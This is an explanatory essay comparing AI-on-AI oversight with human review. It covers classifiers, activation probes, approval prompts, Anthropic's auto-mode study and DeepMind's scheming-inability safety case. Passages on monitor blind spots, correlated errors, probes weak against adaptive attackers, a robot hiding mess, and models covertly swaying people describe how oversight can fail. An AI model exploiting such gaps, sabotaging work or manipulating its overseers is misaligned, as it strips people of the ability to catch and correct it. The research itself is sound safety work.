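# AI Oversight of AI Compared with Human Oversight, and the Case for Checking Before Delivery

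## What it means for one AI system to oversee another

AI oversight of AI means using one AI system to check another's work. Suppose a shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails. A customer asks for a refund, and the assistant drafts a reply promising one. Before the reply goes out, a second model checks it against the shop's refund rules. If the draft follows the rules, the software sends it. If not, the software can block the draft, have a model rewrite it, or pass the case to an employee, which is called escalation.

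In this example, the assistant is the overseen system and the second model is the AI overseer. The employee provides human review by reading a draft and approving, changing or rejecting it. The overseer can also be the same model as the assistant, called separately and given a different job. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where the code writer and code reviewer are built on one underlying model.

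Developers turn to AI overseers mainly because people cannot read everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that even if people could work out whether any single action by a powerful AI system was acceptable, doing so for every action would cost too much. Checking a limited number of actions by hand will probably keep the system safe in the average case, but it can leave rare and serious failures unaddressed. A cheaper AI judge can check vastly more cases, though the paper acknowledges that cheap judges will be less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they check. An AI overseer therefore gives up some quality of judgement for wider coverage, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much quality is lost.

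### Oversight and control

Regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate them by timing and purpose. Control consists of operational measures, such as a dose limit built into an infusion pump, that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. A bank exercises oversight, for example, when it discovers a fraudulent payment and reverses it.

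Oversight and control depend on each other. An alarm can prevent harm only if someone or something can act on it, so Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some form of control.

By these definitions, a model that can hold back an email is closer to control than to oversight, though this depends on where one draws the boundaries of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with quality inspection at the end. This can be seen as a production line and a separate inspector who rejects finished goods, or as one production system with a control inside it. The shop's email service can be seen in the same two ways, because the check comes after the drafting model has finished but before the service has sent anything. Since the customer deals only with the whole service, it makes sense to judge the assistant and its overseer together,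 as Manheim and Homewood also recommend.

Other researchers use "oversight" more broadly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) applies "AI oversight" to language models that score other models' answers or label their training data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This definition includes stopping a single output before it does harm, which Manheim and Homewood would classify as control. In this broader usage, oversight includes both checks that block outputs and reviews that only report.

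Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as a human task. Software may support it, but one or more people must monitor and intervene. The paper cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems, so an AI overseer can help those people but cannot take their place.

### What an AI overseer reads

AI overseers come in four main kinds, which differ above all in what they take as input.

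The oldest kind of AI overseer is a small trained classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to a written policy, and the classifier learns which features go with which label. The policy is never part of the input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so the classifier has to infer the rules from the labels. It is fast and costs little to run, but if the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, someone has to label new examples and train it again.

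A language model can instead take the written policy as an input, together with the content to judge, and return a verdict with its reasoning. The gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. This method is slower and uses more computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of total compute on this kind of safety reasoning. The company also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. In fields such as biology, it uses both methods: small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a reasoning model reviews it.

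A reviewer agent also uses tools to look for evidence. For the shop, it might look up the order date instead of trusting the date in the draft. The best-documented examples review code. Most earlier attempts gave the reviewing model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding text, which hides how a change interacts with the rest of the program. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a reviewer access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

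The last kind, an activation probe, works on the inside of the overseen system. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. These lists are the model's activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small model trained to pick out a pattern in them. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations *x* by a set of learned weights *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

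score = (1/*n*) × Σ *w* · *x*

If the score passes a chosen threshold, the software flags the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The overseen model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. Their best probes performed about as well as language models instructed to do the same job, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

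However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and the new designs still did little against attackers who adapt. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind now uses probes of this type in Gemini. An outsider who sees only a model's answers could not use one, because a probe needs access to the model's internals.

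### When the check happens

A pre-delivery check is one that an output must pass before it reaches its recipient, or an action must pass before the system carries it out. The shop's email check is an example. OpenAI does something similar with its video generator Sora 2, evaluating outputs step by step as the system produces them and blocking unsafe ones. Pre-delivery checks cause delay, since every output has to wait until it has been checked.

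A person or another model can also check a task without holding it up, by watching the steps as they happen and interrupting if something looks wrong. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files and running programs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, shows that this watching can be minimal. The developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly, then only glanced at the agent while it worked, or skipped watching and relied on reviewing the result.

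Post-hoc monitoring examines outputs, actions or logs after delivery. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI uses a monitor to review its internal coding agents' sessions, including their internal reasoning, within 30 minutes of each session's end and send suspicious cases to people. This can lead to a repair or an investigation, but it cannot stop the original action, which has already happened.

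Whether a check comes before delivery depends on what counts as delivery. If an agent must wait for approval before it deletes a file, that is a pre-delivery check, even if the task has been running for an hour. A code review comes after the code is written but before it is added to the product. Manheim and Homewood's labels (ex-ante, in-flight and ex-post) refer to the deployment of a whole system, so a check on one email from a running service is in-flight on their scale.

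### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Any check that either flags an item or lets it pass has four possible outcomes. It can catch a bad item, miss a bad item, raise a false alarm over an acceptable one, or correctly let an acceptable one pass. Here are invented figures for 1,000 of the shop's draft emails:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 40 (catches) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
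| Acceptable drafts | 38 (false alarms) | 912 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are bad before any check, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of bad items that the overseer flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because an overseer that passed every item would be right 95% of the time without catching any bad ones.

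Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the overseer. With base rate *r*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If the assistant improves until only 5 drafts in 1,000 are bad and the overseer doesn't change, precision falls from 51% to about 9%, meaning that about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

Making an overseer more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the right setting depends on how the overseer is used. Trębacz and colleagues wanted their code reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit of a correct finding exceeded the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. They accepted a somewhat lower detection rate, reasoning that programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For checks used to train a code-writing model, they recommend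 a more sensitive setting, because false alarms do less harm there than missed bugs.

All these measures assume that somebody knows which items are truly bad, but often nobody does. In one test, Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer against problems that people had already found and confirmed, so a bug that everyone had overlooked could not count as a miss.

Error correlation measures how much two judges tend to be wrong on the same items, beyond what their error rates alone would produce. Suppose the assistant and its overseer are each wrong about 10% of items. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of items, but if they have identical blind spots, both will be wrong on the same 10% and the overseer will catch none of the assistant's errors. False agreement occurs when both accept something false. Neither objects, so the shop's records look the same as they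 would for a correct pass.

### From scalable oversight to live products

The research behind these systems grew out of a training problem that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called scalable oversight. The problem is how to make a system behave safely when its designers can only rarely evaluate what they really want. For example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so they rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt. But a robot trained on visible dirt alone may learn to hide the mess. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining a few time-consuming evaluations with many quick, imperfect ones.

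Six years later, the emphasis had moved from cost to ability. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They tested a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. Participants could question an unreliable AI assistant but made the final judgement themselves. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. The experiment had only ten participants, and the researchers excluded two of them for scoring too well without help.

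In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model to make some of the judgements that people usually make. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains a model to produce the kind they prefer. Bai and colleagues first had a model criticise and revise its own harmful answers. Then they had a model compare pairs of answers for harmlessness, following about ten written principles, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback alone. However, the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new assistant because it was designed not to be evasive. The researchers warned that their approach further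 automates decision making and may obscure it.

AI checking has since moved from training into live products. Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Google has added a separate model to its Chrome browser to check the actions of a browsing agent. OpenAI lets a second agent approve risky steps in Codex, as described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would replace most requests for a user's approval in its coding tool.

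## How well human reviewers catch errors

Whether an AI overseer is good enough depends partly on how well people do the same job. Human review is still the usual check on AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems that Pan and colleagues studied relied primarily on human evaluation.

### What effective review requires

Human review works only if the reviewer can detect the error, has the skill and time to judge it, and has the power to intervene. Suppose a shop employee approves refund emails written by an AI. If the screen doesn't show order dates, the employee can't tell when a draft promises a refund after the deadline. An employee with 400 drafts to approve before lunch doesn't have time to look the dates up. And if the software sends every email regardless of the employee's decision, the employee can't stop a mistake even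 after spotting it.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue that a person can intervene in an agent's work in time only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control what it is allowed to do. In the systems they observed, builders mostly offered ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, because these are easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Raw logs rarely provide such an account. In one test, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

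Passi and Singh also describe an error that no check of the output would have caught. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly moved at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

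Reviewers may not realise they have missed an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed those that didn't and remained highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

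### When errors are rare

People are poor at watching for rare events. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the operators of automated plants and aircraft, cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working.

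Rarity also affects people who are actively searching. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in laboratory tasks such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, people can go from missing 10% of targets to missing 30% to 40% when targets become rare. Professionals show the same pattern. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when six radiologists later read all 100 scans as one set.

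The main cause is a change in how much evidence people demand before they flag something. Signal detection theory separates this threshold from sensitivity, which is the ability to tell bad items from acceptable ones:

sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false-positive rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A hypothetical reviewer who flags 90% of bad items and 10% of acceptable ones has a sensitivity of 2.56 and a threshold of 0. If the threshold rises to 0.76 while sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer flags only 70% of bad items and 2% of acceptable ones. The share of bad items missed triples from 10% to 30%, although the reviewer can tell good from bad as well as before.

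A better AI assistant can therefore make its human reviewer worse at catching errors. Customers may still benefit. If 50 drafts in 1,000 are bad and the reviewer misses 10% of them, 5 bad emails go out. If only 5 are bad and the reviewer misses 40%, 2 go out. But the review contributes much less than its original detection rate would suggest.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to AI outputs, because the experiments mostly use images rather than text or code. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the threshold rose only when people got feedback after each decision on whether they had been right.

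### When the AI has already given an answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and people made almost no mistakes on most images. But participants helped by a biased AI made more errors than unassisted participants on the images where its advice was wrong.

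Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. This can happen whether the answer comes from a machine or a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source matters in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, already marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an algorithm had. The suggestion was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair ones.

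With the harsh suggestion, teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Their headline figure of a 22% larger error is based on this adjusted estimate, while the unadjusted difference is about 14%. With the lenient suggestion, the labels made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

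Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected under both labels. The suggested grade was 3 points out, and even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade corrected only a little over half of the mistake, although the right and wrong answers were marked in front of them. Goulas and colleagues report strong anchoring on the suggested grade, but every teacher saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. It also involved no real pupils, and the researchers note that the ambiguity and time pressure of real grading could make teachers either more or less deferential.

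Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Reviewers can therefore fail by rejecting good outputs as well as by accepting bad ones.

### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Agents that ask permission for many small steps also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex, possibly long before anything goes wrong. There is less evidence on approval fatigue with agents than on rare errors, and much of it is self-reported. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described approving commands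 without examining them.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Bainbridge's "irony of automation" is that the more advanced an automated system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. The operator then needs more skill than usual but has had little practice, because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge feared that the operators of her time were relying on skills learned from running plants manually, which later generations would not have. She also noted that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check those decisions is an "impossible task".

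Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, so they become less able to judge the agent's results as they delegate more.

Training could make this worse. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approvals will reward outputs that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Users would then check the outputs of later versions even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this loop is possible but have not measured it.

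Mitchell and colleagues' broader conclusion also goes somewhat further than the evidence. Much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. It suggests that delegating a task weakens the skills involved, but it doesn't quite show that reviewing AI's work does too. The distinction hardly matters for someone who both uses and supervises an agent, which is the case that concerns them most. It matters more for a specialist reviewer who still regularly does the task unaided.

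Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents' abilities change.

### An assumption about human oversight at DeepMind

Some arguments that AI systems are safe depend on the assumption that human oversight works. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a structured argument, called a safety case, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe enough to deploy. DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. An AI system under similar oversight would then need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model was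 not that stealthy.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that this human baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making an analogy with employees, which did not specify who would review the model's work or who could stop it. They added that AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can read, and that many copies of one model can fail in the same way.

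They also gave counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch a deliberate saboteur, but they show that a disastrous change can pass ordinary controls without anybody trying to hide it.

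DeepMind had acknowledged several of these weaknesses, including that people might trust AI more than they trust colleagues. The reviewers objected that its argument still depended on the assumption. They also pointed to DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

### What people still contribute

People often know things that are not in the record. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did better when they had contextual information the AI lacked. At the end of the grading experiment, some of the Greek teachers gave examples of this from their own work, such as a pupil who had been ill or a class that had missed lessons because its teacher was absent. The shop could give an AI overseer more of its records, but an employee may remember a phone call that nobody wrote down.

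Human reviewers also have values that come from outside the overseen system's training data. When the teachers explained their reservations about AI grading, three-quarters of their comments concerned moral or ethical blind spots, especially a failure to consider individual circumstances. A human reviewer may therefore object to something that two similar models would both accept. But this independence is not guaranteed, since participants in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* kept making the AI's mistakes after its help had ended.

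A person can answer for a decision by explaining it to the people affected and accepting the consequences. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused. For example, a shop employee who must approve 400 emails before lunch can be blamed for errors, but their approval does little to protect customers.

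### Redesigning human review

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign human review instead of giving up on it. Some of their proposals deliberately add friction, such as requiring reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted work, enforcing breaks, or training reviewers to recognise typical errors. Companies could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge made similar suggestions for plant operators, including a short period of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator.

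Planting known errors has some of the best experimental support as a way to help reviewers catch mistakes. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Participants found more of the rare targets when the researchers added either 50 displays with known targets or a short block in which half the displays had one, and gave feedback on the added displays. False alarms stayed rare. But another experiment suggested that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the planted ones, so planted errors may not help reviewers find unfamiliar kinds of mistake. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening.

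Results for other remedies are mixed:

- **Friction:** Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people wait before answering failed to eliminate the extra misses. That doesn't rule out the benefits of recording a view first, which is meant to prevent anchoring.
- **Better displays:** Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.
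- **Warnings:** In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been told that the AI could err later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The warning also reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

Mitchell and colleagues base their case for rotation and regular unaided practice on research into automation, including studies that found weaker skills in people who used AI over long periods. They present no trial in which these measures helped people overseeing AI agents catch more errors, and they ask other researchers to evaluate such protocols.

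## Can an AI reviewer replace a human one?

The claim that an AI reviewer can replace a human one could mean that the AI catches as many faults as the person did. It could also mean that the AI catches every fault the person would have caught, or that it can fill the person's whole role, including hearing complaints and answering for decisions.

An AI overseer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 50 of the shop's draft emails are bad, and an employee catches 30 of them while an AI overseer catches 40. The AI catches more, but it may miss 10 of the 30 that the employee catches, perhaps because those drafts contradict something the shop promised a customer by phone. If the shop replaces the employee with the AI, fewer bad emails go out, but those 10 now reach customers.

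Researchers can measure both kinds of catching. The rest of a reviewer's role raises questions of accountability, which no detection rate can settle.

### Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts

One of the most direct comparisons comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running many commands. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look dangerous. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether it was as safe as relying on a typical user.

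The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

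The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught the remaining 110.

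| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had to get past both the classifier and the person, the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the person would have raised that by only 0.6 percentage points.

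The table also shows that the classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people refused, or 96%. People refused 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked more harmless to people.

### Habitual clicking and careful review

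Anthropic concluded that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Showing that the classifier judges commands better than people do would require further evidence.

The dangerous commands were obvious, so a programmer who read one would presumably refuse it most of the time. The 13.6% therefore mainly reflects how seldom people read the prompts. People also tend to miss rare targets, such as a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment included no group told to look for danger and no group that reviewed only a few important decisions.

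Users seem to behave differently when the decision is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. These rates don't measure how often users catch problems. Someone may reject a harmless plan because they wanted something else, and since most commands are safe, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But the figure for plans shows that the same users don't approve everything by reflex. Careful review also has limits, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with faults that caused no visible failure.

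The testers may also have differed from real users. They had nothing to lose, and someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which would normally encourage care. Even if real users caught such commands five times as often as the testers did, they would catch 68%, still well below 89%.

A high detection rate means little without a false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's article gives no false-positive rate for the experiment. However, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode from April 2026, cites earlier Anthropic figures for real use: the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions and missed 17% of bad ones. The independent test used cases where the user's aim was clear but the limits of their permission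 were not, and the classifier missed a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic has changed the classifier since then, but the result suggests that its advantage is greatest when the danger is obvious.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But Willison (2026) pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting deliberate attacks.

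In practice, the classifier often replaces a weaker check than a person reading every command. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Careful human review might do much better than the testers did, but many users had already opted out of reviewing at least some commands.

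### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the company could exclude harm that users had requested.

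Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison covers real work and real damage, which the experiment could not, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The grades came from a model, which could have misjudged what users had asked for.

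The selection of sessions matters most, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions and so depend on how readily the safety systems flag each mode. Suppose 6 out of 10,000 sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published percentages can't rule it out. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would be a much better test.

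### Comparisons with other human reviewers

Other studies have compared AI with people who were paying more attention, or who knew the task better. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) asked people and AI models to advise an investor. As in AI oversight, both groups read a proposal and decided whether to object, though neither was checking an AI system's output. The 12 proposals ranged from ordinary index funds to outright frauds, such as a scheme promising 40% a year with no ups and downs. Seven models took part in 3,360 conversations, and 1,201 American adults each advised on one proposal.

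People endorsed the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did. But the models also endorsed sound investments less often, 44.1% of the time compared with 78.3% for people. An adviser who never endorsed anything would also avoid endorsing every fraud, so the result could partly reflect caution.

The sensitivity formula given earlier for human reviewers can separate caution from skill, if failing to endorse an investment counts as flagging it. By this measure, people's sensitivity is about 1.9. The models endorsed no frauds in their 1,680 conversations about them, so the formula gives no finite value, but if they had endorsed one, their sensitivity would be about 3.1. The models were therefore both more cautious than people and better at telling frauds from sound investments. They also gave almost no warnings about sound investments, so when they didn't endorse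 one, they were usually only withholding a recommendation.

The models' advantage mostly held when the investor pushed back, although one older model, GPT-4o mini, sharply weakened its warnings. People dropped their warnings more often than the models did, but many of them may not have been trying hard. At that stage, 29% of the participants who had first given a warning wrote a reply that was off-topic, was too short to assess or gave no judgement.

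The frauds in the study also matched descriptions that regulators publish, but real frauds are rarely so clear. Participants didn't have to be financial professionals, so it is unclear how the models compare with licensed advisers. The study could help a shop choose between an AI and an untrained employee, but it would be much less useful to a bank with a fraud department.

Trained reviewers did better than AI in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, by Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025). Their task was brand safety, which means identifying videos that advertisers don't want next to their advertisements. The researchers tested six models on 1,500 videos from social media, covering drugs and alcohol, death and conflict, and content for children. They scored each reviewer with F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number:

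F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Professional reviewers scored 0.98, and the two best models scored 0.91. Reviewing the videos cost $974 with people and between $25 and $459 with the models. One of the two best models cost $28, about a thirty-fifth of the human price.

OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms than Google's Gemini models but missed 17% of the risky videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other top scorer, detected 98% of the risky videos, while people detected 97%. But its precision was 84%, compared with 98% for people. This means that across the 1,500 videos, the model wrongly flagged roughly 150 safe ones and people wrongly flagged about 15. Gemini 2.0 Flash and one other model mistook a video about a lawn care company, titled "grass dealer", for drug content.

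These figures may overstate the human reviewers' advantage. The correct answers came from the firm's own professional reviewers, with a senior colleague checking a sample, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly disagreeing with a human mistake. More than half of the videos were risky, so people didn't face the difficulty of watching for rare events. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well have closed the gap. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand-safety company, though it isn't obvious which result would benefit the company more.

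Some companies have already started replacing human moderators. In *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. Meta says its AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in its latest tests. But in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't.

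Both accounts could be true. Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while decisions about some groups of users get worse. Levi and colleagues also found that their models did worse on videos that weren't in English.

### Whether AI and people find the same faults

An AI that catches nearly all faults must also catch nearly all of those that a person would. If the AI catches a share *a* of the faults and the person catches a share *h*, then

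share caught by both ≥ *a* + *h* − 1

Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the risky videos and people caught 97%, so at least 95% of the videos must have been caught by both. The model therefore caught at least 98% of what people caught. But when detection rates are low, there may be no overlap at all. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, one system found 64% of the critical flaws that the researchers had pooled from several reviewers, while human reviews found 31%. These add up to less than 100%, so the AI could in principle have missed every flaw that people found, despite finding twice as many.

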